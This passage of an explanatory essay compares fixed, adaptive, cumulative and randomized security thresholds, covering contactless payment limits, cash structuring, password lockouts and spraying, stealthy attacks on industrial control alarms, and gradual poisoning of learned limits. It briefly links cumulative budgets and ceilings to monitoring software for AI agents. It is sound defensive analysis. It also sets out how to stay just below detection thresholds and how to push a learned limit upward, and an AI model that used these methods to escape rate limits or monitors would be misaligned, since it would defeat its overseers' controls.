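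The FCA calls this a worst case and thinks it very unlikely. More people now pay by phone than in 2021. Banks also have to refund customers for unauthorised payments, so a bank that sets its limit too high bears most of the direct cost. This gives banks a stronger incentive to set limits carefully than shops have to stop card testing.

The benefit of a higher limit also looks small. According to data in the consultation, 82% of contactless payments are below £25 and over 90% are below £50. A higher limit on single payments would not affect these payments, though a higher limit on the running total could prevent some PIN requests.

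### Objections and replies

The FCA received 155 submissions from the public on its final proposal, and 84% opposed it. People who write to a regulator may not be typical, but a representative survey for the trade body UK Finance had a similar result, with 76% saying the single limit should be £100 or lower. The main worry was fraud, particularly against vulnerable customers.

In response to the March paper, 56% of industry respondents preferred no change. UK Finance, which represents the banks, warned that a higher limit would bring little economic benefit and might encourage card theft. The Electronic Money Association (2025), a trade body for payment firms, supported the risk-based rule because it would let firms use recorded fraud indicators for their own customers to decide when to run the check.

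The FCA replied that most objectors assumed banks would raise or remove their limits, which it didn't expect to happen soon. This is a reasonable answer to the fear of an immediate rise in fraud, but it relies on banks continuing to behave as if the old rule were in force. The FCA gave no evidence about how much fraud there would be if banks replaced their caps with risk models, and it noted that neither supporters nor opponents had provided data.

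It did delay the start by three months so that firms could coordinate and tell their customers, and it strengthened its guidance on vulnerable customers. It also told firms to consider letting customers set their own limits, which many respondents had asked for. Most large high street banks already offer this, but fewer than 1% of the customers who could change their limit do so. Personal limits are useful for the few who want them, but they won't protect many people unless the default is also sensible.

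### What the banks did

The large banks kept their £100 contactless limit on the day the cap ended. City AM's *Banks keep £100 contactless limit despite new powers* lists Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, Nationwide, NatWest, Santander and the online bank Monzo among them. Revolut and Starling hadn't yet said what they would do. Retail Systems' *Contactless card limits scrapped* also reported that banks were holding off on changes.

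A fixed cap can outlast the law that created it when equipment has been built around it. Many card terminals in UK shops are programmed to decline contactless payments at £100, according to the FCA's consultation, so if only one bank raised its limit, its customers' larger payments would still fail at those terminals. Firms also worried that different limits at different banks would confuse shoppers and shops.

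Firms may first change the limits on the running total and the number of payments, where they told the FCA they would like more flexibility. Customers might notice only that they enter their PIN less often. The UK reform provides almost no evidence about whether a risk-adaptive limit works better than a fixed one until some banks change their limits and others don't.

### Cash reports and structuring

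A published limit on contactless payments doesn't help a thief much, because the thief still has to stop spending once a purchase requires a PIN. A reporting threshold is easier to exploit, since anyone who knows it can split a large sum into smaller ones and avoid the report. For decades, US banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury. The bank still accepts the money, so an honest customer loses little. But a customer with $45,000 can avoid the report by depositing $9,000 on each of five days. Splitting cash transactions to avoid a report is called *structuring*.

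*Ratzlaf v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1994, concerned a gambler who brought $100,000 in cash to a Nevada casino to pay off part of a debt. Casino staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000, but could accept a cashier's cheque. After learning that banks had to report large cash transactions too, he bought cheques for less than $10,000 each, every one from a different bank. The threshold changed his behaviour, and no single bank saw the whole sum, just as no single small shop sees the whole of a card-testing attack.

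US law responds partly by requiring a bank to add together the cash transactions that it knows were made by or on behalf of one person in a single business day. Two deposits of $6,000 at different branches on the same day therefore require a report. The total doesn't include deposits made on other days or at other banks.

Congress also made structuring a crime in 1986. The crime is splitting the money to avoid the report, so the law applies even if the customer earned the money legally. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned the gambler's conviction because the government hadn't proved that he knew structuring was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement later that year. A ban on deliberate evasion can cover people who stay below any threshold, but prosecutors have to prove intent, which a pattern of deposits doesn't always reveal.

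Finally, if a bank suspects that a customer is splitting transactions to stay below the main threshold for cash reports, it must report the activity once the transactions total $5,000, and it may not tell the customer. This resembles a reactive limit set below the fixed one, except that the response is an investigation, which the customer may never notice.

Some of the reports are false positives. A restaurant that takes about $9,000 in cash each day and banks it every evening produces the same series of deposits as someone splitting up a large sum. The number of reports is also a poor measure of how much structuring occurs, because it includes honest customers who look suspicious and misses structurers who look ordinary. The $5,000 threshold applies to the total of the deposits, so making each one smaller doesn't avoid it. A customer who is structuring escapes a report only if the whole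 pattern looks like normal business.

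## Password guessing: counting attempts or weighing them

A website can weigh wrong passwords by risk instead of counting them, much as the $5,000 threshold applies to the value of suspicious cash transactions rather than their number. A stranger who tries the most popular password on someone's account may have about a one-in-a-hundred chance of getting in, but almost no chance with a random string of letters.

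The usual defence does not account for this difference. Under a *K-strikes* rule, the server locks an account after K wrong passwords, and a correct password resets the count. The owner can unlock the account by waiting or by confirming their identity, for example through an emailed link.

### Choosing the number of strikes

A low strike limit K locks out honest people who mistype or misremember their passwords, while a high one gives attackers more guesses. In *DALock*, Blocki and Zhang (2022) cite earlier researchers who recommended ten strikes to reduce lockouts, and others who suggested five as a compromise.

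They assume that people get their password wrong in 7.5% of attempts, which allows a rough estimate of how often legitimate users would be locked out. If each mistake is independent of the last, the chance of three in a row is 0.075³, or about one in 2,400. Someone who logs in twice a day for 180 days then has a 14% chance of at least one lockout under a three-strikes rule, and less than 0.1% under a five-strikes rule. Real mistakes are probably less independent, since a user who can't remember whether their password ends in an exclamation mark may get it wrong many times in a row.

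An attacker's benefit depends on which passwords people choose. The first five rows of this table are based on password collections from Blocki and Zhang, and on the assumption that the attacker tries the most popular passwords first.

| What the attacker has to guess | Chance with one guess | Chance with ten guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Password from the CSDN collection | 1.29% | 3.72% |
| LinkedIn | 1.53% | 2.82% |
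| RockYou | 0.89% | 2.1% |
| Yahoo | 1.1% | 1.9% |
| 000webhost | 0.081% | 0.48% |
| Random six-digit code | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

Ten password guesses are nearly eight times as likely to succeed on a site like CSDN as on one like 000webhost, and thousands of times as likely as ten guesses at a random code. The same fixed cap on attempts therefore allows very different amounts of harm.

The attacker can also get more than K guesses. Under a three-strikes rule, they can make two wrong guesses, wait until the owner logs in and resets the count, then make two more. If the owner logs in twice a day, this allows up to 720 guesses in 180 days without a lockout. Under a ten-strikes rule, it allows 3,240. The attacker has to estimate when the owner logs in, which isn't difficult if the owner checks their email every morning.

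### NIST's limit of 100 failures

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets rules for federal agencies' login systems, and many other organisations follow them. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) allow at most 100 consecutive failed attempts with one authenticator, such as a password or a code generator, on one account. The system must then disable that authenticator until the user links it to the account again. Agencies may set a lower limit.

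NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses to balance the chance of a correct guess against the trouble of recovering an account, and gives a six-digit code as its example. An attacker with 100 guesses has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing such a code. Popular passwords are much easier to guess, so NIST also requires sites to reject passwords on a *blocklist* of common or compromised ones, and to set a 15-character minimum when the password is the only check.

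Password blocklists and attempt limits are meant to work together. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* recommend a blocklist large enough to cover the passwords that attackers are likely to try before they reach the limit. According to NIST, very large blocklists add little benefit because the limit already restricts guessing. But NIST also recommends resetting the count after a successful login. If someone logs in twice a day, an attacker who stops at 99 failures between logins could make 35,640 guesses in 180 days, so a blocklist designed for 100 guesses may be too short.

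NIST permits several adaptive measures below its fixed limit of 100 failed attempts. A site can require a test to detect automated programs before each attempt. It can make the user wait after a failure, increasing the wait from, say, 30 seconds to an hour as the user nears the limit. It can also consider whether the IP address, location, timing and browser are normal for that user.

An older version of a software-security standard, quoted in OWASP's *Anti-automation controls are effective at attacks*, allows at most 100 failed attempts per hour on one account. Because the limit is hourly, it permits up to 2,400 guesses a day, whether or not the owner logs in.

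### One password on many accounts

Attackers rarely need to make many guesses at the same account. *StopGuessing* (Tian, Herley and Schechter, 2016) explains that an attacker with a limited number of guesses gets into the most accounts by trying the most popular password on all of them, then the second most popular, and so on. Security specialists call this *password spraying*.

If a site has a million accounts and its passwords are like RockYou's, one guess per account opens about 8,900 of them. Each account's counter shows at most one failure, as it would if the user had mistyped the password once. Even a one-strike rule wouldn't stop the attack, because it would lock an account only after the guess had failed. Increasing delays on each account don't help much, since the attacker can try other accounts while waiting.

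The card-testing attack in the Newcastle study went undetected because each shop saw only its own share of the guesses. Here the site receives all million attempts, but counting them by account splits them up again. The site needs to count them another way, such as by internet address or by the password tried.

### Locking someone else out

A lockout rule also lets anyone who knows a username lock the owner out by entering K wrong passwords. If three wrong passwords lock an account for a day, an attacker can keep it locked with three requests a day. Keeping a million accounts locked would take about 35 requests a second.

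The documentation for *StopGuessing* warns that the failed guesses in a spraying attack can lock every account on a site, even if the attacker doesn't intend this. Tian and colleagues suggest that this danger is one reason three-strikes rules seem uncommon at large providers. Another reason is that a badly configured email program may keep submitting an old password and lock out its own user.

CSF Tools' *Unsuccessful Logon Attempts*, which reproduces a US government security requirement, says most automatic lockouts are temporary because of the potential for denial of service, an attack that stops people from using a system. A temporary lockout limits the damage from a single attack, but the attacker can lock the account again when it reopens. With a higher K, the attacker needs more requests to lock the account, but even NIST's maximum of 100 is trivial for a program.

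NIST recommends its adaptive measures to make such lockouts less likely. A delay or a test for bots slows the attacker before failed attempts reach 100. Some services still rely on much lower fixed limits. In 2020 an anonymous user asked ARIN, which manages internet addresses in North America, to stop locking accounts after five failures. The user proposed a limit closer to 100, together with CAPTCHAs or increasing waits (ARIN, *ACSP Suggestion 2020.16*).

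### Adding up the popularity of wrong guesses

DALock, short for "distribution-aware lockout", keeps the strike count and adds a second count that gives more weight to popular passwords. Each time someone enters a wrong password, the server estimates the share of users who have chosen that password and adds it to the account's *hit count*. The account locks when either the hit count or the number of consecutive strikes reaches its limit.

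In Blocki and Zhang's example, three wrong guesses with estimated popularities of 3%, 1.7% and 0.8% raise the hit count to 5.5%. A correct login resets the strike count but not the hit count, so the attacker can't gain a new allowance by waiting for the owner to log in. The hit count is a cumulative budget, a kind of limit also used in security software for AI agents.

This lets the server allow more honest mistakes. In another of the paper's examples, a user whose password is "J.S.UsesStr0ngpwd!" remembers the phrase but not the exact spelling. He tries "JohnUseStrongPassword" and two similar versions, which would lock him out under a three-strikes rule. Hardly anyone else uses these passwords, so they add almost nothing to his hit count and he can keep trying. An attacker who tries two very popular passwords locks the account at once.

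In an early version of the idea, *Distribution-Aware Password Throttling Mechanisms*, Nesen and Blocki proposed estimating a password's popularity from the 32 million passwords in the RockYou collection. A password that didn't appear there would count as half an occurrence, or about one in 64 million. If the limit were 5%, a user could enter 3.2 million such typos before reaching it. The limit on consecutive strikes is therefore still needed to stop an attacker who tries huge numbers of rare passwords.

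### Why the hit count limits harm

The hit count is useful because a password's popularity is also the attacker's chance of success. If 3% of users have chosen a password, an attacker who knows nothing about a particular user has a 3% chance of opening the account with it. The chance that one of several different passwords works is the sum of their popularities.

Suppose the estimates are accurate and the limit on the hit count is *H*. The attacker can make another guess only if the popularities of the earlier wrong guesses add up to less than *H*. The attacker's total chance of success is therefore less than *H* plus the popularity of the last guess, which is at most that of the most common password.

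With a limit of 5% and the three passwords from the example, the first two guesses bring the hit count to 4.7%. The account is still open, so the attacker can make the third guess, which brings the total chance of success to 5.5%. But an attacker who understands the system would save the most popular password for last. They could begin with the 1.7% and 0.8% passwords, add others worth 2.4%, and reach a hit count of 4.9%. The 3% password would then bring their total chance to 7.9%, just below the maximum of 8%.

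This limit holds however many internet addresses the attacker uses and however slowly they guess. A spraying attack across a million accounts would break into fewer than 80,000 on average. A patient attacker can stay below the alarm level under any of these rules, but DALock keeps the total harm below a known maximum. The usual reactive limit has no such guarantee, since whether it does better than a fixed cap depends on how often and how quickly it detects an attack.

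However, the limit covers only one allowance, so the attacker can start again if unlocking the account resets the hit count to zero. This matters most if the site lets anyone unlock an account by solving a CAPTCHA, one of the options in the paper. Blocki and Zhang point out that attackers can pay people to solve CAPTCHAs. A code sent to the owner's phone would be safer.

The attacker always gets a first guess, so no setting of the hit count can lower the chance of a successful guess below the share of accounts that use the most common password. On a site like LinkedIn, that chance is at least 1.53%. To lower it further, the site has to stop people from choosing the most popular passwords.

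### Results from simulated accounts

Blocki and Zhang tested DALock on simulated accounts, with passwords drawn from eight real collections, including RockYou, Yahoo and LinkedIn. Each simulated user was active for 180 days and logged in, on average, between twice a day and once a month. About 68% of mistakes were typing errors, and in the rest the user entered one of five passwords they used elsewhere. The attacker knew how popular each password was and how DALock worked, including its popularity estimates.

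In one simulation, the attacker broke into 0.05% of accounts protected by DALock. Among accounts that nobody was attacking, DALock locked out 0.08% of users, compared with 4% under a three-strikes rule. That 4% is close to the 4.3% expected from extending the earlier calculation to the simulation's whole mix of frequent and occasional users.

The comparison for break-ins is less clear. According to the summary of an earlier preprint, *DALock* (2020), the attacker broke into 1% of accounts under a ten-strikes rule, but the published summary gives the same 1% for a three-strikes rule.

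The 0.05% result also appears to come from a simulation in which the site banned the 10,000 most popular passwords. It can't come from a site that allows any password, because in all eight collections a single guess at the most popular password would open at least 0.081% of accounts. The detailed results in the *DALock* preprint allow a fairer comparison with the three-strikes rule.

| Passwords allowed | Break-ins with three strikes | Break-ins with DALock |
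|---|---|---|
| Any | About 4% | About 2% |
| All except the 10,000 most popular | About 0.092% | About 0.048% |

DALock roughly halves break-ins in each row, but banning popular passwords reduces them about fortyfold, even with an ordinary three-strikes rule. A site that could make only one change would therefore do better with the ban. DALock's main advantage over three strikes is that it locks out far fewer honest users while also improving security.

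The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of the ban because it assumes that people who can't have a popular password choose among the remaining ones in the same proportions as everyone else. In practice, someone who can't use "password1" may try "password2", and attackers can predict this.

The simulation may also understate lockouts, because its users never forget their passwords completely and their devices don't keep submitting old ones. Blocki and Zhang acknowledge that they would need a long study of real users to measure usability properly. Their 0.08% figure also excludes accounts under attack. DALock may make deliberate lockouts easier, since an outsider might need to try only two popular passwords instead of making ten wrong guesses.

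### When the popularity estimates are wrong

The limit on harm depends on how accurate the popularity estimates are. If 1% of users have a certain password and the server estimates 0.1%, guessing it counts toward the limit as only a tenth of its true chance of success. Blocki and Zhang treat the attacker's choice of guesses as a *knapsack problem*, which involves choosing the set of items with the highest total value that fits under a weight limit. Here an item's value is the password's true popularity and its weight is the estimated popularity. Finding the best set can take too much computation to be practical, but they found that a simple method worked well on real password collections.

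Moderate errors in the popularity estimates do limited damage. If every estimate is at least half the true popularity, the guesses that fit within the limit have at most twice the chance of success that the server calculates. With a limit of 5% and a most popular password of 3%, the attacker's maximum chance then rises from 8% to 13%. A few badly underestimated passwords could raise it much more.

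The server can make its estimates by using a *password strength meter*, a program that predicts how easy a password is to guess, or by counting how often its own users choose each password. A readable list of those passwords would be dangerous if stolen, so Blocki and Zhang use a 20-megabyte *count sketch*, a compact table that gives approximate counts without listing the passwords. They add random noise so that someone who steals the table learns little about any one user's password, but this makes the counts less accurate.

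*Popularity is Everything* (Schechter, Herley and Mitzenmacher, 2010) had already proposed a similar table for a different purpose. Its system would let people choose any password that wasn't too popular with other users. This would limit the use of the most popular passwords, which DALock alone can't protect against a first guess.

### Scoring addresses instead of accounts

StopGuessing also gives more weight to popular guesses, but it totals the weights for each internet address. An ordinary address limit blocks any address with more than a certain number of recent failures. An office of 500 people who share one address would produce about 38 failures each morning if 7.5% of their logins failed. A limit of 20 would block the whole office, while an attacker with many addresses could make 20 guesses from each.

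Tian and colleagues replace the count with a score. A wrong guess adds more to the score if many earlier failed attempts used the same password, because attackers repeat popular guesses and honest users rarely make identical mistakes. A likely typing error adds less. Submitting the same wrong password to the same account again adds nothing, since an attacker learns nothing from it and a badly configured email program may do it repeatedly. The system is also more lenient with a browser that has logged in to the account before.

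StopGuessing also blocks an address at a lower score if the account's password is weak. It doesn't need to store a list of these accounts, which would help anyone who stole it. It only has to decide whether to block a login when the entered password is correct, so it can use that password to set the threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 10 for a very common password and 100 for a rare one, and an attacker's address has a score of 30. If the attacker correctly guesses a very common password, the server still reports it as wrong, so the attacker doesn't learn that the guess was right. If an honest user at the same address enters a rare password correctly, the server lets them in.

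The same secrecy can frustrate honest users. Someone with a common password might enter it correctly several times and be told each time that it is wrong. Blocki and Zhang present DALock's open lockouts as an advantage for this reason.

An attacker can keep an address's score low by guessing less popular passwords, but those guesses are less likely to succeed. In simulations by Tian and colleagues, attackers who avoided common passwords broke into even fewer accounts than those who did not try to evade detection. With an ordinary count of failures, an attacker can still guess the most popular passwords and only has to send them more slowly.

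Attackers can get around an address score by using more addresses. Suppose each address can try the most popular password on five accounts before the system blocks it. An attacker with 10,000 addresses can then make 50,000 guesses, which would open about 445 accounts on a site like RockYou. DALock's hit count doesn't depend on addresses, but it locks out the account's owner when an attacker reaches the limit. A site could use both, so that the address score stops most attacks before they lock many accounts.

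The evidence for StopGuessing also comes from simulations, and its designers warn that results will vary between sites. If a site can adopt only one of their techniques, they recommend protecting users with frequently guessed passwords more aggressively. They got their best results by combining the scoring system with a ban on common passwords.

### When the first guess is right

Popularity is a poor measure of risk when the attacker knows something about the user. If someone's unusual password leaks from one website, an attacker can try it on their other accounts. Few other people have chosen that password, so a wrong guess would add almost nothing to the hit count. If the user has reused it, the first guess succeeds without any failed attempts to count. The DALock simulations don't include such targeted attacks.

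Guessing based on stolen passwords can be very effective. Nisenoff, Golla and colleagues (2023) examined their university's exposure to such attacks over twenty years. They searched for its usernames in data from hundreds of breached websites and in a dozen large compilations of stolen data. Using the passwords they recovered and small variations of them, they guessed the passwords of 32.0% of the accounts matched to a university email address. That is far higher than the attacker's success rate in any of the DALock simulations described here, though it applies only to accounts with a match in the stolen data.

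*Risk-based authentication* can still help here, because it examines the login as well as the password. *Improving Password Security* describes a site that lets the user in if the risk is low, for example because they are using their normal device. The site asks for more proof, such as confirmation by email, if the device is unfamiliar, and refuses access if the risk is high. An attacker in another country who has the right password may therefore fail, while the owner can still log in from their own laptop.

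Risk-based authentication is less disruptive than asking everyone for a second proof of identity at every login. *Pump Up Password Security!* (Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that users consider it more usable than equivalent two-factor authentication and just as secure. The paper presents the first long-term analysis of the method on a large online service with real users. A new user has no login history to compare against, but the results suggest that a well-configured system can start to benefit users after only a few logins.

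Even so, few online services used the method at the time. Wiefling and colleagues attribute this partly to a lack of tested public information about how to set it up. *Evaluation of Real-World Risk-Based Authentication at Online Services Revisited* (2023) notes that the exact thresholds between low, medium and high risk affect both security and usability. A strict threshold would challenge many people who are travelling or have bought a new phone, while a loose one would admit attackers who use an address near the victim and copy the victim's usual browser settings.

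## Industrial control: how much harm fits under an alarm

An attacker who copies a victim's habits closely enough can pass a login check, whatever its thresholds. Engineers who protect waterworks and power grids face the same problem and have measured how much damage an attacker can do without setting off an alarm.

In a plant, sensors report quantities such as water level to a controller, a small computer that opens valves and runs pumps. An attacker who falsifies the reported level can make the controller overfill a tank. To detect this, monitoring software predicts each reading from the physics of the plant. For example, the level should rise at a known rate when the inlet is open. Engineers call the difference between the prediction and the reading the *residual*, and a residual above a set threshold triggers an alarm. An attacker who knows the prediction and the threshold can keep the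 false readings just close enough to the prediction to avoid the alarm.

### Measuring undetected damage

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the alarm and always stays below its threshold. The usual measure of an alarm, the share of attacks it catches, is useless here because it is always zero. The measure can also mislead, as it did in early trials on a water-treatment plant, where one alarm caught every simple attack the researchers tried but a more careful attacker could still make the water dangerously acidic.

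They compared alarms using two other numbers: the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time, such as metres of water per second, and the average time between false alarms. A lower threshold reduces the deviation but produces false alarms more often, so the better alarm is the one that allows a smaller deviation for the same time between false alarms. They preferred a time to a percentage because a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means one false alarm every 17 minutes if the software checks every second, but one every six weeks if it checks every hour.

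They tested two kinds of alarm. A *stateless* alarm depends only on the current residual. A *stateful* alarm adds up residuals over time, so a small error that persists can eventually set it off. Most of the earlier studies they reviewed used stateless alarms.

One test used a tank in a room-sized water-treatment plant. The controller closed the inlet when the reported level reached 0.8 metres, and the tank would overflow at 1.1 metres. The attacker reported a level that rose more slowly than the real one, and needed a gap of 0.3 metres between the two to cause an overflow. With the stateless alarm, an undetected attacker could spill a lot of water unless the threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. The stateful alarm prevented a spill at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

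That is still eight or nine false alarms a day for one tank, and over 800 a day for a plant with a hundred such alarms. The figure is rough because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three false alarms.

In another part of the plant, a pump adds acid to the water, and a pH below 5 damages pipes and filters. When the stateful alarm used the most detailed of three physical models, an undetected attacker needed more than five minutes to push the pH that low, compared with less than three minutes when it used a simpler linear model. The alarm could not keep the pH above 5 indefinitely with any of the models, so the operator would need another way to discover the attack, such as testing the water by hand.

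Stateful alarms also did better on data recorded at a large American water facility and in a simulated power grid. In the grid, they did not do better at thresholds so low that a false alarm would occur every two or three seconds.

In the grid simulation, the effect of an attack also depended on the controller's design. If the controller responded only to the current error in the grid's frequency, an attacker who tampered with its commands could keep the frequency wrong for a long time. A controller that also added up past errors brought the frequency back to normal, but it allowed larger temporary swings, which can damage generators.

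None of this helps against an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator (a device, such as a pump, that carries out commands), because they can make all the readings match the prediction. Urbina and colleagues also warn that an automatic response to a false alarm must not make the plant unsafe.

An attacker who keeps every reading below the threshold also stops the false alarms that normal operation produces, and their absence may be a clue to the attack, according to *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017). If false alarms occur at random, 170 minutes apart on average, the chance of a whole day without any is only about one in 5,000. A more careful attacker can set off alarms at the usual rate, but that gives operators something to investigate.

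Operators can also act before any alarm sounds. In *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues proposed warning operators when a plant is close enough to an unsafe state for an undetected attack to succeed. In their simulations, the warnings came well before an attack could do damage. Similarly, a bank could watch an account more closely while its balance is large, even if nothing looks wrong.

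### The cumulative-sum alarm

Urbina and colleagues' stateful alarm uses a *cumulative sum*, which also works for action counts. The software keeps a score, *S*, which starts at zero. After each period, *S* becomes max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*), where *x* is the number of actions in that period and *k* is an allowance for normal use. The alarm sounds when *S* exceeds a threshold. Quiet periods lower the score but never below zero, so an actor can't save up a month of unused allowance for one large burst.

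Suppose *k* is 50 actions an hour and the threshold is 150. An actor can take 200 actions in the first hour, which raises *S* to 150, and then 50 an hour without setting off the alarm. An actor who takes 100 an hour sets it off in the fourth hour.

No other pattern gives an undetected actor more in the long run. Each hour changes *S* by at least *x* − 50, and *S* can't exceed 150, so the actor's total over *T* hours is at most 50 × *T* + 150. The table compares this with a fixed cap of 100 an hour.

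| Length of attack | Most actions without a cumulative-sum alarm | Most actions under the fixed cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 200 | 100 |
| 3 hours | 300 | 300 |
| 10 hours | 650 | 1,000 |
| 24 hours | 1,350 | 2,400 |
| 1 week | 8,550 | 16,800 |

The fixed cap allows less harm in attacks shorter than three hours. In longer attacks, the cumulative-sum alarm allows less, while still letting an honest customer take 200 actions in an occasional busy hour. The calculation is the same as for a token bucket with a capacity of 150 and a refill rate of 50 an hour.

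In a long attack, *k* matters much more than the threshold. Doubling the threshold to 300 gives a patient attacker 150 more actions in a day, while doubling *k* to 100 gives them 1,200 more.

The operator can't set *k* very low, though. An honest customer who averages 60 actions an hour adds ten to *S* every hour and sets off the alarm in the sixteenth, even if no single hour looks unusual. So *k* has to be above the honest average, and an attacker can always work at about the pace of an honest customer. An operator could set *k* separately for each customer from past behaviour, but an attacker may then be able to change what counts as normal.

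### Walking a learned limit upward

Suppose an account's limit is 1.5 times its baseline, an estimate of normal use. After each hour, the software updates the baseline by adding 90% of the old value to 10% of that hour's action count. A customer who normally takes 40 actions an hour has a limit of 60. If an attacker takes over the account and uses the whole limit for an hour, the baseline becomes 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42, and the limit rises to 63.

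If the attacker always uses the full limit, the baseline grows by 5% an hour and is about ten times as high after 48 hours. The attacker can then take more than 600 actions an hour without ever having exceeded the limit.

In general, if the latest period has weight *w* and the limit is *m* times the baseline, the baseline is multiplied by 1 + *w*(*m* − 1) each period. A smaller weight only delays the problem. With a weight of 0.01, a tenfold rise takes about 19 days. The software can't just refuse to raise the limit, because an honest, growing business produces the same pattern.

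Researchers call this kind of attack *poisoning*. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied it in software that learns a computer network's normal traffic. The attacker adds junk traffic during the learning so that the software later misses an attack. In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker adds the junk gradually, which takes much less of it and only moderately more time, according to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*.

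*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) calculates how far an attacker can shift a simple detector, which flags any new data point more than a fixed radius from a centre, the average of past points. If the detector averages all past data, each new point moves the centre less than the one before. With *n* original points, an attacker needs to add at least *n*(e^*D* − 1) more to move the centre by *D* radii. For 1,000 original points and a shift of three radii, that is at least about 19,000 points.

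But a detector that keeps all its old data adapts slowly to legitimate changes. If it uses a fixed window of 1,000 points, the attacker needs only 3,000 points. The centre moves by the same amount each time because the radius is fixed, whereas the limit in the earlier example moves further each time because the gap between the baseline and the limit also grows.

The attacker can do much less if other people supply most of the data, because their normal behaviour pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the data, the expected shift is at most ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. That is about 0.05 radii for a 5% share and one radius for a 50% share. Using real web traffic and 20 kinds of attack, Kloft and Laskov calculated that attackers would need to supply between 5.5% and 15% of the traffic. For one attack, they predicted a minimum of 15.2%, and in a simulation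 that attack succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

A baseline for one account has no such protection, because an attacker who controls the account supplies all the data. A baseline shared by many customers is safer. Suppose an attacker runs a tenth of the accounts at 1.5 times the baseline, *b*, and the other customers keep to their old average, *b*₀. The baseline stops rising when *b* = 0.1 × 1.5*b* + 0.9*b*₀, at only 6% above *b*₀. However, a shared limit suits honest customers with unusual usage less well.

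Kloft and Laskov also suggest pausing the learning when false positives rise. Their attacker moves the centre away from some honest points, which the detector then flags. Checking for false positives gives no warning when an attacker raises an account's limit, since a higher limit blocks fewer honest actions.

Later work studied poisoning in industrial plants, where some alarms use neural networks that keep training on operating data. The title of Kravchik and Shabtai's *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) suggests that such alarms can resist gradual poisoning. However, *Poisoning Cyber Physical Attack Detectors Extended* describes how an attacker can poison them through corrupted sensors, so this resistance isn't guaranteed.

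### Calculating a hard ceiling

A hard ceiling does guarantee a maximum number of actions, whatever the software has learned. If the ceiling is *H*, the limit each hour is the smaller of *H* and 1.5 times the baseline, so an actor can make at most *H* × *T* actions in *T* hours. In the earlier example, a ceiling of 100 an hour stops the limit from rising after 11 hours, and the attacker makes about 4,550 actions in 48 hours instead of about 11,300.

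The operator should calculate *H* from the harm they can accept. If they calculated it from recent use, an attacker could raise it the same way they could raise the limit. Suppose a company can accept a loss of £10,000 on one account, a harmful action costs at most £2, and staff review each account every 48 hours. The highest acceptable ceiling is 10,000 / (48 × 2), or about 104 actions an hour.

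If staff reviewed accounts only once a week, the ceiling would have to be about 30 actions an hour, which is less than the customer in the example normally uses. The company would then have to review accounts more often, make each action less dangerous or accept a larger loss. A ceiling is also useful when a threshold rises after each intervention, as it does in Du and colleagues' software for AI agents.

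### Secret thresholds

Some bank customers split up cash deposits to stay just below a threshold. A defender may try to prevent this kind of evasion by keeping the threshold secret. Secrecy makes an attacker's first attempt riskier, but the attacker may eventually discover a fixed threshold. If attackers can see whether the system blocked them, they can find a threshold between 1 and 1,000 in about ten attempts by halving the range each time. Losing an account after each failure would make this harder, but the defender still can't guarantee that the attacker won't find the threshold. Kloft and Laskov follow a standard principle of computer security and assume that the attacker knows how the system works.

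*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) similarly assumes that the attacker knows the defender's strategy and causes as much damage as possible before detection. The defender chooses the fixed threshold, or the schedule of changing thresholds, that minimizes loss in this worst case. The result holds without secrecy but depends on how well the defender has estimated the damage and the delay before detection.

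Attackers can also exploit predictable investigations. *Game theoretical modelling of network/cybersecurity* (2019) gives the example of a defender who investigates only alerts about high-value targets. An attacker can then attack moderately valuable ones without worrying about detection.

### Random thresholds

A defender can also choose a new threshold at random at the start of each period. Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) modelled this as a game in *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*. The defender picks from a known list using fixed probabilities, and the attacker may know both but not the current choice. Since each choice is independent, an attacker who watches earlier periods learns only the probabilities, which the model already assumes the attacker can work out.

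The defender wants to minimise the cost of false alarms plus the damage from attacks. With two thresholds, Umsonst and colleagues' theorem says that there is an equilibrium in which the defender randomises if, and only if,

false-alarm cost of the strict threshold ≤ false-alarm cost of the loose threshold + expected damage from the worst attack that the loose threshold misses.

In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. With more than two thresholds, the condition compares the two loosest thresholds. If the condition fails, losses from false alarms are so large that the defender should always use the loosest threshold.

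For example, suppose the strict threshold is 60 actions an hour and the loose one is 100. False alarms do as much damage each hour as 20 harmful actions under the strict threshold and 5 under the loose one. The condition holds, because 20 is less than 5 + 100. In equilibrium the defender uses the loose threshold 60% of the time, so an attacker who makes 100 actions has a 60% chance of escaping detection. If detection leaves the attacker with nothing, their expected gain is equivalent to 60 successful actions, the same as they could get safely by making 60 actions.

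| Defender's choice | Cost of false alarms | Total cost if detection undoes the harm | Total cost if the first 60 actions stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 60 | 20 | 80 | 80 |
| Always 100 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| 60 or 100 at random | 11 | 71 | 95 |

Random thresholds give the defender the lowest guaranteed cost if detection undoes all the harm. Umsonst and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is strong and mostly benefits the defender. It can be reasonable in a plant if operators can stop an attack before it does damage. But if a rate limiter stops a thief after 60 payments, the thief may keep all 60. A thief who tries for 100 payments then gets 84 on average, and the defender would do better to always use the strict limit. A payment company could make the assumption more realistic by holding payments for a day so it can cancel them after an alarm.

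Random limits also make it hard for honest customers to plan. The model accounts for false alarms but not for this uncertainty. A business that needs to make 80 payments an hour would exceed the limit in 40% of hours, without knowing in advance which ones. If the limit were always 60, the business could at least spread out its payments or ask for a higher limit.
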